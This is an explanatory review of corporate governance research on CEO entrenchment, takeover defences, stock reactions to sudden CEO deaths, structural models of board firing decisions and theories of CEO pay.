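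One possible reason is that investors find long-term research hard to value. A company that spends heavily on it may have a low share price and attract a cheap bid, so its managers may cut the research to avoid a takeover. A stronger right to resist takeovers makes such cuts less necessary. The evidence is better than a simple comparison of companies with and without pills, but states may not have passed the laws at random. Gompers and colleagues note that large companies lobbied for some state takeover laws.

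Evidence on staggered boards is also mixed, although a board cannot introduce one overnight. Bebchuk and colleagues cite studies in which share prices fell when companies announced a staggered board and rose when they announced plans to remove one. They also cite researchers who think investors' concerns are exaggerated.

### Whether insulated boards make better dismissal decisions

A takeover defence may protect a bad CEO, but also directors who want to keep a good one after a run of bad luck. Google made a related argument for its non-voting shares, saying that shareholder pressure tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities for quarterly results.

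Fisman, Khurana and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, model a board that faces two personal costs. Dismissing the CEO costs the directors *C*, perhaps because of friendship or fear for their own seats. Going against shareholders' wishes costs them *S*. If *q* is how much better the CEO is than the average successor, the board dismisses the CEO when

*q* < −*C* + *S*, if shareholders want the CEO to go

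*q* < −*C* − *S*, if shareholders want the CEO to stay.

Defences that protect the board from shareholders lower *S*. This makes the board's decisions worse if shareholders judge CEOs correctly, but can improve them if shareholders mistake luck for ability. Suppose shareholders make that mistake, *C* is $3 million and *S* is $2 million. Without shareholder pressure, the board would dismiss any CEO who was more than $3 million worse than the average successor. With that pressure, it would also dismiss an unlucky CEO who was $2 million worse, but it would keep a lucky one who was $4 million worse. The company would gain $2 million from the extra dismissal and lose $4 million by keeping the lucky CEO.

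Fisman and colleagues tested the model on 1,304 forced departures at S&P 1500 companies from 1994 to 2007. They measured defences mainly with the 24-provision index, and performance by comparing each company's ratio of profit to assets with its industry's.

| Performance at companies with more defences | If defences protect bad CEOs | If defences protect boards from shareholders' mistakes | Result |
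|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement after a dismissal | Larger | Larger | Larger |
| Before a dismissal | Worse | Better | Better |
| Under CEOs who stay | Worse | Better | Better only for CEOs at high risk of dismissal |

The differences were small. At companies with about three more provisions, profit as a share of assets improved by roughly 0.3 percentage points more in the two years after a dismissal. The change in the year before the dismissal was also about 0.3 points better.

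The result for CEOs who stayed is the most relevant to whether boards were right to keep them, but also the weakest. Fisman and colleagues estimated each CEO's risk of dismissal from tenure and past performance, then looked at the third with the highest risk. With the 24-provision index, CEOs in this group whose companies had more defences went on to perform slightly better, but the difference was only marginally significant. With the six-provision index, each extra provision was associated with performance about 0.15 points lower among the CEOs at lowest risk and almost no difference among those at highest risk. This suggests that the six defences did less harm when CEOs were at high risk of dismissal, not that they helped.

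Another reason for caution is that Fisman and colleagues may have counted some voluntary departures as forced. They classified a departure as forced if the CEO was under 60, had not died and did not later appear in the data as CEO of another company, and they did not check press reports. The indices also mix rules that protect the board with rules, such as golden parachutes, that mainly protect executives.

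Still, the idea fits Jenter and Kanaan's evidence that CEOs lose their jobs after industry slumps they did not cause. It also suggests that a board's independence from the CEO differs from its responsiveness to shareholders. Fisman and colleagues found that the apparent benefits of the 24-provision index were greatest where dismissal would have been easy, because the board had more independent directors or the CEO was fairly new. Each extra provision reduced the odds of a forced departure by about 4% among CEOs in their first five years, but had no clear effect on longer-serving CEOs. Fisman and colleagues do not claim that defences are good for companies overall.

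### How common defences are

Bebchuk and colleagues report how many large US companies had each of the six provisions, leaving out companies with dual-class shares.

| Defence | 1990 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered board | 59% | about 60% |
| Golden parachutes | 53% | about 70% |
| Poison pill | 54% | 55–60% |
| Supermajority for mergers | 39% | about 32% |
| Limits on bylaw amendments | 14% | about 23% |
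| Limits on charter amendments | 3% | about 3% |

These figures are a poor guide to companies in 2026. By 2014, fewer than 10% of large companies had a precautionary pill, according to Catan, although any board could still adopt one. Staggered boards have probably become less common too, since shareholder proposals against them won 91% of votes held in 2003 and 2004. Their decline would matter more than that of pills, because a company generally needs its shareholders' approval to bring a staggered board back.

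### Activist investors and CEO departures

Activist investors can put pressure on a CEO without buying the company. A poison pill that takes effect at 10% or 15% ownership still lets an activist build a stake of 5% to 9% and campaign for board seats. A staggered board limits the activist to a third of the seats in one year, but even two or three new directors can raise doubts about the CEO that other directors had kept to themselves.

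Jenter and Lewellen found more performance-induced turnover around the time an activist disclosed a stake, and Saffari counted dozens of CEO exits at companies that activists targeted. But the poor results that attracted the activists may explain many of these departures.

Defences could still affect these exits even though most campaigns end in a settlement. An activist who could win all nine board seats at the next annual meeting can demand a new CEO before the vote. If the board is staggered and only three seats are up for election, the threat is weaker, and the directors can more easily keep the CEO by offering the activist a seat or two.

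## What sudden deaths show about a CEO's value

Activists who demand a new CEO and directors who resist them often disagree about whether a successor would do better, and ordinary CEO changes are poor evidence for either side. Boards tend to replace CEOs after bad results, which often improve anyway through regression to the mean. Investors also anticipate many departures, so the share price reflects part of the effect before the announcement.

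An unexpected death comes closer to removing a CEO at random, because the board does not choose when it happens. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) found no sign of poor share returns in the two years before sudden deaths, which suggests that trouble at the company did not cause the deaths. They left out ten suicides because company performance might have contributed to them.

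### How an event study works

An event study measures how a share price responds to news. Ekkayokkaya, Paudyal and Sreesing (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, describe the usual steps:

1. Find the day on which investors first learned the news. Using the wrong day can make a real effect disappear.
2. Choose a short period around that day, since every extra day adds unrelated price movements.
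3. Use earlier data, often a year or two of daily returns, to estimate how the shares normally move with the market: expected return = *α* + *β* × market return.
4. Subtract the expected return from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

Suppose *α* is 0 and *β* is 1.2. On the day a company announces its CEO's death, the market rises 0.5% and the company's shares fall 4.4%. The expected return is +0.6%, so the abnormal return is −5%. If the company was worth $1 billion, the news cost shareholders $50 million. Jenter and colleagues subtract only the market's return, a common shortcut that would give −4.9% here.

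### What the price change measures

The change in shareholder value after a sudden death has three parts:

(successor's contribution − CEO's contribution) + (CEO's pay − successor's pay) − transition costs.

Each part is the amount investors expect over the years the CEO would otherwise have stayed. In the example, suppose they expected the CEO to add $100 million more than a successor and to be paid $60 million more. Finding a successor and handing over the job cost $10 million. The change is −$100 million + $60 million − $10 million = −$50 million.

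If the CEO's extra pay had been $130 million instead, the shares' total value would have risen by $20 million, even though the CEO was more able than the successor. A rise after a death can therefore mean that the CEO was wrong for the job, or was suited to it but overpaid.

Jenter and colleagues point out that if boards always chose the best CEO for the money and could hire without difficulty, a CEO's sudden death would never raise the share price. The board would already have hired any candidate who offered shareholders more.

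### Small averages and large individual reactions

Johnson, Magee and colleagues (1985) studied 53 deaths of senior executives in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*. The deaths occurred between 1971 and 1982, according to Quartz's *What really happens to stocks when a CEO dies*. They had little effect on share prices on average, but individual companies' returns varied unusually widely around the announcements. Shares rose 3.5% after the deaths of founder CEOs and fell about 1.2% after those of other CEOs, according to Nguyen and Nielsen (2014) in *What death can tell*.

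Jenter and colleagues studied a larger sample of 449 US CEOs who died between 1980 and 2012, including 152 who died suddenly, with no earlier sign of ill health. Share returns were available for 145 of the sudden deaths. From one trading day before the announcement to two trading days after it, the average abnormal return was −1.0%, too small to distinguish from zero.

Around that average, a tenth of the companies lost at least 13% and another tenth gained at least 11%. In an ordinary four-day period shortly before the deaths, the same companies' equivalent figures were about −6% and +6%. Reactions may also have grown over time. Craig Crossland and colleagues compared 240 sudden deaths between 1950 and 2009 and found larger falls and rises in later decades, according to Mendoza College of Business' *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs’ importance*.

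Investors could be wrong about what a CEO contributes, so Jenter and colleagues compared the companies' later results with those of similar companies. In the third of cases with the worst share-price reactions, return on assets fell by 3.2 percentage points relative to similar companies over about the next two years. In the third with the best reactions, it rose by 2.0 points. Companies in the first group were also 14 points more likely to fail within three years, again adjusting for results at similar companies, although this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

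These results suggest that investors can partly tell which CEOs are helping their companies. But a fragile company might lose more value on bad news and be more likely to fail, whoever runs it. Matching companies by size and industry only partly solves this problem.

### Whose deaths raise the share price

The CEO's age made a large difference, as did the company's size and how recently it had joined the stock market.

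| Group | Average abnormal return | Sudden deaths |
|---|---|---|
| CEO under 59 | −3.4% | 78 |
| CEO aged 59 to 65 | +0.3% | 43 |
| CEO over 65 | +4.4% | 24 |
| Founder under 59 | −5.9% | 22 |
| Founder over 65 | +7.0% | 11 |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% | 46 |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% | 45 |
| Listed within the past six years | −4.0% | 53 |
| Listed for longer | +0.7% | 92 |

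Founders as a group were no different from other CEOs, because losses after the deaths of young founders offset gains after the deaths of old ones.

Age alone does not explain the gains. After controlling for company size and other differences, Jenter and colleagues found that shares rose 3.7% after the death of a CEO aged 62 or older who had served at least 14 years. Shares barely moved after the death of a CEO in the same age group who had served for less time. The researchers suggest that long-serving CEOs and founders are often entrenched, while an older CEO without that protection stays only if still performing well.

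Lower pay for the successor could also explain a rise in the stock price, but probably explains little of it. In the 48 cases with usable pay data, CEO pay usually increased after a death, and the average yearly change was 0.05% of the company's market value. Even when Jenter and colleagues assumed that each pay difference would last ten years, removing the effect of pay did not narrow the spread of stock price reactions.

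How companies handled the succession did not explain the pattern either. Half of the companies took more than two weeks to name a permanent successor, but neither the delay nor the choice of an outsider was clearly linked to the share-price reaction. Jenter and colleagues conclude that investors were mainly reacting to how well the CEO suited the company. But the recorded CEO and company characteristics together explained at most 35% of the variation in share-price reactions, so a CEO's age and tenure are a poor basis for judging an individual case.

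### How much of the value CEOs keep

Nguyen and Nielsen studied how executives and shareholders divide the extra value an executive brings. Their sample was 149 top US executives who died suddenly between 1991 and 2008, 81 of them CEOs.

They estimated what a replacement would earn, based on the company's size, industry and year, and subtracted this from the executive's actual pay. They multiplied the difference by the number of years the executive would probably have stayed, about five on average, and compared this total extra pay with the share-price reaction.

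For each additional dollar of extra pay, shareholders lost about 41 cents when the executive died. The executive had therefore been expected to add about $1.41 and to keep $1 of it, or 71%. If *b* is the change in shareholder value per dollar of extra pay, the executive's share is

1 / (1 − *b*) = 1 / (1 + 0.408) ≈ 0.71.

For CEOs alone, the share was 65% (95% confidence interval: 52% to 85%), far above the 2% to 20% that some market models of pay imply.

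The estimate may be too high because extra pay is hard to measure. It depends on guesses about the replacement's salary and how long the executive would have stayed. Random errors in measuring extra pay would push *b* towards zero, making executives appear to keep more of the value than they do.

Nguyen and Nielsen also estimate that a typical difference in ability between an executive and a replacement is worth 5.6% of the company's value a year. They treat this as an upper limit, because the calculation attributes every price movement around a death to ability.

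Share prices rose after 63 of the 149 deaths, and Nguyen and Nielsen infer that these executives earned more than they contributed. The count is unreliable evidence for this, because many share prices would have risen by chance. In Jenter and colleagues' sample, 43% of companies beat the market around the announcement, but about 49% did so on each of two ordinary days just before it. The unusual size of the gains is better evidence that some CEOs were costing shareholders money.

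### When the CEO is in hospital

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) measured the effect of a CEO's temporary absence by matching hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. INSEAD (2020) describes the companies as small and medium-sized. A ten-day hospital stay by the CEO reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely. The effect was about half as large when another senior manager was in hospital.

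Ten days in hospital can mean a much longer absence from work. Danish employees who spent even four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay.

Poor results might make a CEO ill, or a CEO might put off treatment until business was slow. Bennedsen and colleagues still found the effect when they looked only at illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and again when they looked only at the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. The effect also held at companies that kept the same CEO.

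This is good evidence that a CEO's work matters, at least in smaller companies. But it compares a CEO at work with the same CEO away, so it cannot show whether a permanent successor would do better or worse.

*Are Executives in Short Supply?* (Sauvagnat and Schivardi, 2023) comes closer to measuring how hard executives are to replace. It uses social security records covering Italy's whole private sector from 2005 to 2015 and focuses on executives who died young. Their firms' return on assets fell by about 0.8 percentage points in the year of the death and the next three years, a large drop from an average of 4%.

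Nearly all the damage occurred where few other executives worked in the same industry and area. Return on assets there fell by 1.8 points and took four years to recover. The new executives had less education and experience, and were more likely to leave within a few years. Where there were many executives, performance did not fall significantly. Large US companies can search more widely, but they may face a similar shortage of people who know the business. Fewer than a quarter of the successors in Jenter and colleagues' sample came from outside the company.

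### Limits of the evidence from deaths

The samples become very small once researchers divide them into subgroups. The average for founders over 65 is based on 11 people, so one or two unusual cases could change it noticeably. CEOs who die in office are also not typical. Among all 449 in Jenter and colleagues' data, the average CEO was 62 and had served for 17 years, and half of the companies had less than $92 million in assets.

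The price reaction also depends on what investors had expected. If they thought a 70-year-old CEO would retire in a year, the death only brings the succession forward by a year, so even a large difference in ability between the CEO and the successor would have little effect on the share price. If the company immediately names an unexpectedly strong successor, the price reflects both the death and the appointment.

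Some investors may hope that a CEO's death will make a takeover possible. If the death raised the chance of a bid at a 30% premium by 15 percentage points, the shares should rise 4.5%, even if the CEO had managed the company well. Takeover hopes probably explain few of the gains, because companies whose CEO died were no more likely to be taken over than similar companies, and the size of the price reaction did not predict which of them were taken over.

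A death also differs from a dismissal. Sauvagnat and Schivardi's model includes a fixed cost of replacing a living executive, such as severance, which a company does not pay after a death. If a successor would be worth $30 million more to a company than the current CEO, but a dismissal would cost $40 million, the CEO's death would raise the company's value even though the board would be right not to fire them. But a board that plans a dismissal can find a successor first, so it may avoid some of the disruption that follows a death.

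### Whether boards keep CEOs because they are hard to replace

Boards of small and newly listed companies, and of companies with young CEOs, often have good reason to fear losing the CEO. If a CEO's death costs shareholders nearly 7% of the company's value, one bad year is a weak reason to dismiss one.

The same defence is weak for long-serving CEOs in their late sixties. When such CEOs died suddenly, investors expected shareholders to be better off under a successor, even though the board had no warning. This fits Graham and colleagues' finding that share prices reacted better to the deaths of powerful CEOs.

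Across all companies in the sample, losing a CEO without warning cost shareholders about 1% of the company's value, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 2.7% to a gain of 0.6%. This estimate includes both the loss of the CEO and the disruption. Such a small average loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that most CEOs are nearly irreplaceable. It is weaker evidence about the CEOs whom boards consider firing, because those CEOs have usually had poor results, while the companies in this sample had been performing normally.

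Boards may also be slow to replace a CEO even when they have a clear reason to. Jenter and colleagues found 80 CEOs whose illness became public before they died or resigned. When these CEOs left, their companies' shares rose an average of 2.1% over four days, which suggests that many had stayed longer than shareholders wanted.

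## Estimates of why boards so rarely fire

A low rate of dismissal could be the right rate, so it does not prove that boards are too slow to act. Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets, changing its CEO costs $130 million, and a CEO whom the board keeps will stay another five years. If a typical poor CEO earns the company $10 million a year less than a successor would, a replacement recovers only $50 million, and dismissing that CEO is a mistake. If the difference is $240 million a year, a replacement recovers $1.2 billion, and boards that dismiss one CEO in 50 each year are probably keeping many they should dismiss.

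How often boards should fire CEOs depends on how much CEOs differ, how quickly a board can tell good ones from bad ones, and how much it costs to replace one. Nobody can observe these quantities directly, but researchers can infer them from behaviour through structural estimation. They write down a model of the board's decision, simulate companies whose boards follow it, and adjust the unknown quantities until the simulated companies resemble real ones. They can then remove one influence, such as directors' personal reluctance, and see how often the simulated boards would fire their CEOs.

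*Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) used this method to create a benchmark for large US companies. According to The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011), Taylor's data cover CEO departures between 1970 and 2006, which he classified with the help of *Wall Street Journal* reports. Boards at these companies fired about 2% of their CEOs a year.

### How the board decides in Taylor's model

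Von Drathen, in *Essays in Empirical Finance*, extends Taylor's model and sets out its equations. As in the standard model of CEO dismissal, each CEO has a fixed, hidden ability, *α*. It is the profit the company would earn under that CEO in the long run, relative to its industry and as a percentage of assets. Profit in year *t*, on the same scale, is

*y*ₜ = *φ* × *α* + (1 − *φ*) × *y*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ,

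where *ε* is luck and *φ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how quickly results move towards the level the CEO can sustain. Suppose a CEO with an ability of +2% takes over a company that earns 2% less than its industry, and *φ* is 0.25. With neither good nor bad luck, profit will be 1% below the industry's in the first year and 0.25% below in the second. A good CEO can therefore have two poor years, which gives the board a reason to wait.

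Directors also have information that does not show up in profits, such as how the CEO spends time, changes in market share and projects that have yet to earn anything. Taylor combines this information into an "additional signal" and uses it to explain why profits are a poor predictor of firings. Von Drathen separates share prices from the board's private information. A typical surprise in share prices changes the board's estimate of the CEO 2.3 times as much as a typical surprise in profits does. A typical surprise in private information changes it 2.1 times as much as one in profits.

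After updating its estimate of the CEO's ability, the board compares keeping the CEO with hiring a successor of unknown ability. It fires the CEO if

*V*(successor) − *c*(firm) − *c*(personal) / *κ* > *V*(current CEO).

Each *V* is the value the board expects from continuing with that person, including the chance to make another change later. The term *c*(firm) is the real cost to the company, *c*(personal) is the directors' own cost, and *κ* is the weight directors give to shareholders' money relative to their own comfort.

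Dividing by *κ* can turn a modest personal cost into a huge one. Suppose directors care about a company's value only because they own 0.5% of its shares. If firing the CEO would cost them the equivalent of $5 million in effort and lost friendship, they will do it only if shareholders gain more than $1 billion, because the directors' share of $1 billion is $5 million. The model would record a personal cost of $1 billion, although the directors' own loss is only $5 million. If they owned 1% of the shares, the recorded cost would fall to $500 million. Taylor does not try to separate how much of the reluctance comes from personal costs and how much from indifference to shareholders.

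### How the data separate the two costs

A board that faces a real cost of $300 million and a personal cost equivalent to $1 billion fires its CEO as often as one that faces a real cost of $1.3 billion and no personal cost, because only the total affects its decision. Researchers can therefore estimate the total from how often boards fire CEOs, but to separate the two parts they also need data on company profits, which only the real cost reduces.

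Von Drathen explains which patterns in the data pin down each quantity:

| Unknown quantity | Pattern that reveals it |
|---|---|
| How much CEOs differ in ability | Differences in average profit between CEOs |
| How much luck affects profit | Variation in profit under the same CEO |
| How quickly the board learns | The fall in profit before a dismissal, the recovery after it, and how early in a CEO's tenure dismissals occur |
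| Real cost of replacement | The drop in profit at the time of a dismissal |
| Total cost of replacement | How often boards dismiss CEOs at each stage of tenure |

The personal cost is the total minus the real cost. No survey of directors or record of their friendships enters the calculation.

### What Taylor found

To reproduce the 2% firing rate, Taylor had to assume that the average board behaves as if replacing the CEO costs shareholders at least $200 million. He attributes most of this to entrenchment, meaning the directors' personal cost of replacing the CEO. According to Von Drathen, Taylor estimated the real cost at 1.3% of the company's assets and the personal cost at 4.6%.

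The Fiscal Times reports much larger amounts, $300 million in real costs and $1 billion in personal costs. Company size may explain the difference, since a total cost of 5.9% of assets is about $200 million for a company with $3.4 billion in assets and $1.3 billion for one with $22 billion. Real costs are also nearly the same share of the total in both versions, 22% and 23%.

For the company with $10 billion in assets, these percentages mean a real cost of $130 million and a total cost of $590 million. If the CEO would otherwise stay five years, shareholders gain from a replacement once the company is expected to earn $26 million a year less under the CEO than under a successor. The board waits until the gap reaches $118 million a year. These figures ignore interest and the option to dismiss the successor later. Taylor estimates that a typical difference in ability between CEOs is worth 2.4%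 of assets a year, or $240 million at this company. With differences that large, many CEOs would fall below the shareholders' threshold, so the simulated firing rate drops to 2% only if boards are very reluctant to fire.

Without the personal cost, boards in the model would fire 13% of CEOs a year. At that rate, about two-thirds of CEOs would lose their jobs within eight years, compared with 15% at the actual rate. Shareholder value would rise by 3%, but profitability by only 0.5%. The gains would be small because bad CEOs would still do some damage before boards identified them, and companies would pay the real cost of replacement more often. Boards already remove the worst CEOs, so the extra dismissals would mostly affect CEOs The Fiscal Times describes as "bad but not horrible".

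The 3% gain also assumes that nothing else changes. In a summary of the paper, Taylor says that entrenchment does harm once a CEO is in office, but that shareholders might sensibly accept a friendly board beforehand to attract a talented CEO. His model does not include that choice. He told The Fiscal Times that fewer people would want the job if boards fired more often. Fired CEOs who go on to run another company typically find one that is 90% smaller, and their pay falls significantly. New CEOs might also avoid risks that would benefit shareholders.

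In the larger half of the S&P 500, Taylor found that the personal cost to directors of firing a CEO was close to zero and even slightly negative, perhaps because directors of well-known companies worry more about their public reputations. These boards could cite his results as evidence that they fire CEOs about as often as shareholders should want. He also found less entrenchment from 1990 to 2006 than in the two decades before, so his overall estimate may overstate how reluctant boards are to fire CEOs today.

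### How later estimates compare

Three later studies used related models. Lyman added a CEO who can divert company money, and a board that uses both pay and the threat of dismissal to prevent it. Von Drathen added share prices and used quarterly data from 1999 to 2008. Remesal (2018), in *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, used the model to infer which departures were dismissals instead of classifying them as forced or voluntary beforehand.

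| Source | Real cost, % of assets | Personal cost, % of assets | Total, % of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1.3 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Lyman | 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Von Drathen | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Remesal | not separated | not separated | 3.4 |

All four totals are large, but the personal part ranges from about a third to more than four-fifths. Von Drathen's split deserves the least weight because the model fits the firing data badly. Its simulated boards fire almost no CEOs at any stage of their tenure, while the rates in the data are 6% to 7%.

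In Lyman's estimates, slow learning is an important reason for keeping a CEO. A typical difference in ability is worth 2.1% of assets a year, but luck typically changes yearly profit by 6.7%. The share of the board's initial uncertainty that remains after *t* years is

1 / (1 + *t* × (2.1 / 6.7)²),

which is about two-thirds after five years and 40% after 15. Even among CEOs at the 90th percentile of pay, about one in four is less able than the average replacement.

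This slow learning is expensive. At the median-sized company in Lyman's data, a CEO at the 95th percentile of ability brings in $155 million more a year than one at the 5th percentile, while the real cost of a replacement is only about $15 million. If the board could be sure that a CEO was very poor, shareholders would gain from an immediate replacement.

Lyman also finds that entrenchment raises CEO pay, because a CEO who does not fear dismissal needs more performance pay to have the same incentive. Without entrenchment, average pay would be 9.1% lower. Entrenchment raises pay by about $907,000 a year for CEOs in the top fifth by ability and $45,000 for those in the bottom fifth.

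*A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching* (Nickerson 2013) models companies that can outgrow their CEO or become too small to make full use of the CEO's talent. It estimates that switching CEOs costs the median company 20% of its yearly earnings, so boards put up with some poor matches. For example, a board whose company earns $100 million a year would not pay $20 million to switch to a CEO worth $15 million more in total. The company forgoes that $15 million, but the loss never appears in its accounts as a cost of turnover. Nickerson estimates that switching costs lower the median company's value by 4.8%, four times as much as a simpler estimate that leaves out these poor matches. This loss could arise even if directors had no personal reluctance to fire anyone.

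### How much independent directors reduce the cost

Lyman finds that the total cost of replacing a CEO is only about 15% higher for boards with few independent directors than for those with many. If the personal cost came mainly from directors who depend on the CEO, it should be much lower for independent boards.

*Board Dynamics* (Lee 2014), a University of Washington dissertation, reached a similar result with data on S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2006. It estimates that directors' personal cost of firing a CEO can be as large as $116 million on average. For a CEO of average ability with fairly strong ties to the board, the estimate is $189 million when half of the directors are outsiders and $159 million, or 16% less, when all of them are. Lee suggests that many directors who are independent on paper still have personal connections to the CEO. But the model's measure of "ties" also includes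 directors' worries about their careers and their dislike of firing people, so the estimate cannot show that friendship is the reason for the cost.

Lee's model could also explain the very small changes in board independence that Graham and colleagues found. Boards in the model become more independent mainly when the CEO is weak, because directors who want to fire the CEO bring in outsiders to make it easier. Weak CEOs then tend to lose their jobs, so researchers rarely observe the change for long.

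In Celentano's model, the board chooses its own independence, how closely it monitors the CEO and how much it pays them. The personal cost of firing has a fixed part, which all directors bear, and a part that grows with the square of the share of directors who are not independent. If that share falls from 40% to 20%, the second part falls by three-quarters. Directors who have served more than nine years also count as not independent, which is stricter than the usual definition.

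Most of the bargaining surplus goes to the CEO as pay, so the board gains little from learning which CEOs are good and has little reason to monitor them. If the board and the CEO had equal bargaining power, monitoring would triple, board independence would rise by 56%, CEOs' average career earnings would fall by 44% and profitability would rise by 3%. Rules that set a minimum share of independent directors have only a modest effect, which is consistent with the small rise in dismissals that Guo and Masulis found after the 2003 listing rules.

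In all of these models, formal board independence makes only a modest difference. Lyman, Lee and Celentano all build on Taylor's approach, so the models do not provide fully independent evidence for this finding.

### What else the personal cost may include

There is some evidence that dismissing a CEO harms directors' careers, from research reported in *Sacking a CEO can 'harm a board director's career'* (Hinks, 2025). But the models calculate the personal cost as whatever reluctance is left after they account for learning and the real cost, so it includes any errors they make about both.

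Real directors may need more evidence than the simulated ones to recognise a poor CEO. If so, they will fire less often, and the model's estimate of entrenchment will include their caution. Taylor and Lyman also assume that a CEO's ability never changes, which Jenter and Lewellen reject. Allowing ability to change could raise or lower the estimate. A board has less to gain from firing a CEO who might suit the company better in two years, but a CEO who was once a good match may also become a bad one whom the board should replace.

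Boards also react to results that contain almost no information. *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) compares CEOs of S&P 1500 companies whose yearly shareholder return was just above zero with those whose return was just below it. Those just above zero were about 1.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, which made their risk roughly half that of the other group. Returns of +0.1% and −0.1% are almost equally good evidence of ability, so a board that learned as these models assume would treat the two CEOs alike. Some directors may be waiting for a loss they can point to in public. If so, part of the measured reluctance comes from a need for justification rather than loyalty to the CEO.

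The available successors matter just as much. Taylor's model, as von Drathen describes it, assumes an endless supply of candidates. If the person a board could actually hire would earn the company 0.5% of assets a year less than the model assumes, the loss over five years would be 2.5% of assets. That is more than half of the personal cost Taylor estimates, and shareholders would also be reluctant to fire the CEO.

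The CEO may even be the reason that no good successor exists. *Succession* (Geelen and Hajda, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which the board learns about both the CEO and a potential successor, whom the CEO can sabotage. Sabotage can make the CEO harder to remove, but it can also backfire and get the CEO fired. When it works, directors who keep the CEO may be choosing the best available option, even though the CEO is entrenched in the ordinary sense.

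Some real costs may also be counted as personal because they arise too late to be measured. Von Drathen counts only costs in the quarter in which the CEO leaves. If a change of CEO reduced profits by a further 1% of assets in each of the next two years, and Taylor's estimate did not include this, the real cost would rise from 1.3% to 3.3% and the personal cost would fall from 4.6% to 2.6%. The total would not change, but most of it would then be a cost to shareholders.

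Hidden firings lead to the same kind of error, because counting too few dismissals raises a model's estimate of the cost of firing a CEO. Jenter and Lewellen estimate that poor performance causes 4.4% to 6.4% of CEOs to leave each year. If boards forced all of these departures, the true firing rate would be two to four percentage points higher than Taylor's 2%. That would close between a fifth and two-fifths of the gap between his figure and the 13% that his model predicts without entrenchment. Hidden firings could therefore explain part of boards' apparent reluctance to fire, but probably not all of it.

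Remesal's results make even this uncertain. His model also avoids press labels, yet his estimated dismissal rate is only 1.2% a year. A lower rate should imply a higher cost, but his total is little more than half of Taylor's. He suggests that the difference may come from the data, the model, or errors in the labels Taylor used. In his model, boards dismiss CEOs to punish a long run of poor results, not to find a more able replacement, so they gain less from each dismissal. The estimated cost therefore depends heavily on the assumed purpose of dismissal.

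Taylor's comparison of large and small companies gives some reason to believe that the personal cost is real. He found almost no reluctance to fire CEOs in the larger half of the S&P 500, and a method that simply exaggerated reluctance should have exaggerated it there too. But some of the reluctance he attributes to directors' personal interests at smaller companies may come from the difficulty of finding anyone better, because good successors may be scarcer there. Remesal finds that, among small companies, those with more independent boards have higher replacement costs. Entrenchment would produce the opposite, and Remesal suggests a lack of suitable successors as one explanation. The share-price falls after sudden deaths were also largest at small companies, although most of those were far smaller than any in the S&P 500.

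## Whether CEO pay reflects power or competition

A CEO who would be hard to replace can ask for more money, so pay is another sign of whether the CEO or the board has more bargaining power. Pay may be high because the directors are too close to the CEO to bargain hard, or because the board has to match what other companies would offer.

### Pay set by friendly directors

Bebchuk, Fried and Walker proposed the managerial-power account of CEO pay in a 2002 article. Bebchuk and Fried argue that pay, which economists usually treat as a remedy for the principal-agent problem, is also part of the problem, because CEOs influence the directors who set it.

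In *Is US CEO Compensation Inefficient*, a review of Bebchuk and Fried's later book, Core, Guay and Thomas summarise the argument that management's control over nominations makes directors beholden to the CEO, and that weak pay committees then agree to pay that is too high and gives too little incentive to perform. Bebchuk and Fried see "outrage" among shareholders and other outsiders as the only limit.

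The managerial-power account predicts that CEO pay will be hard to add up as well as high, because outsiders can object only to pay they notice. Suppose a $20 million salary would cause a public outcry but a $12 million salary would not. Directors who want to please the CEO can pay $12 million in salary and the rest in less visible forms, such as a generous pension or a consulting contract after retirement. Pensions and deferred pay can also save tax, so their use alone does not show that a board is hiding anything.

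### Pay set by competition for talent

Gabaix and Landier give the leading market explanation of CEO pay in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In their model, companies compete for CEOs of differing talent, and the largest companies hire the most talented because talent is worth more where more money is at stake.

Suppose one CEO would raise any company's value by 0.1% more than another. The better CEO is worth an extra $10 million to a $10 billion company and an extra $5 million to a $5 billion company. The larger company must pay a premium of at least $5 million, or its smaller rival will outbid it. If both companies grow sixfold, the rival can offer up to $30 million extra, so the minimum premium also grows sixfold, even though neither CEO has become more talented.

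With many companies and CEOs, the model gives

pay = *D* × (size of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (size of the CEO's own company)^(1/3),

where *D* is a constant and size means market value. Gabaix and Landier take the exponent of about one-third from data on how pay varies with company size. The two exponents add up to 1, so pay rises in proportion when all companies grow together.

| Companies that grow sixfold | Pay is multiplied by |
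|---|---|
| All of them | 6 |
| Only the CEO's own | 1.8 |
| All except the CEO's own | 3.3 |

A CEO can get a large raise even if their company has not grown, because other companies can now offer more. Gabaix and Landier (2006) calculated that large US companies became six times as valuable between 1980 and 2003, and that this could explain all of the sixfold rise in CEO pay over the same period.

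Many theories could explain why CEO pay and company value both rose for 20 years, so a period when value fell is a better test. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that average company value fell by 17% from 2007 to 2009 and CEO pay by 28%. Over the next two years, value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. Pay moved in the direction the model predicts both times, but it fell further than predicted. By 2011, company value was only about 1% below its 2007 level, while pay was still about 12% below.

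### Pay for luck

If boards pay for talent, a CEO's pay should not rise because of events outside the CEO's control, such as changes in oil prices or exchange rates. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this in a 2001 study that Bebchuk and Fried cite as evidence of managerial power. They estimated how much of each company's performance came from such events and measured how pay responded to that part. Pay rose about as much for gains due to luck as for gains in general.

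The market account could also explain this. When oil prices rise, every oil company becomes more valuable, so each can offer more for a good CEO. Gabaix and Landier's equation predicts that CEO pay would then rise.

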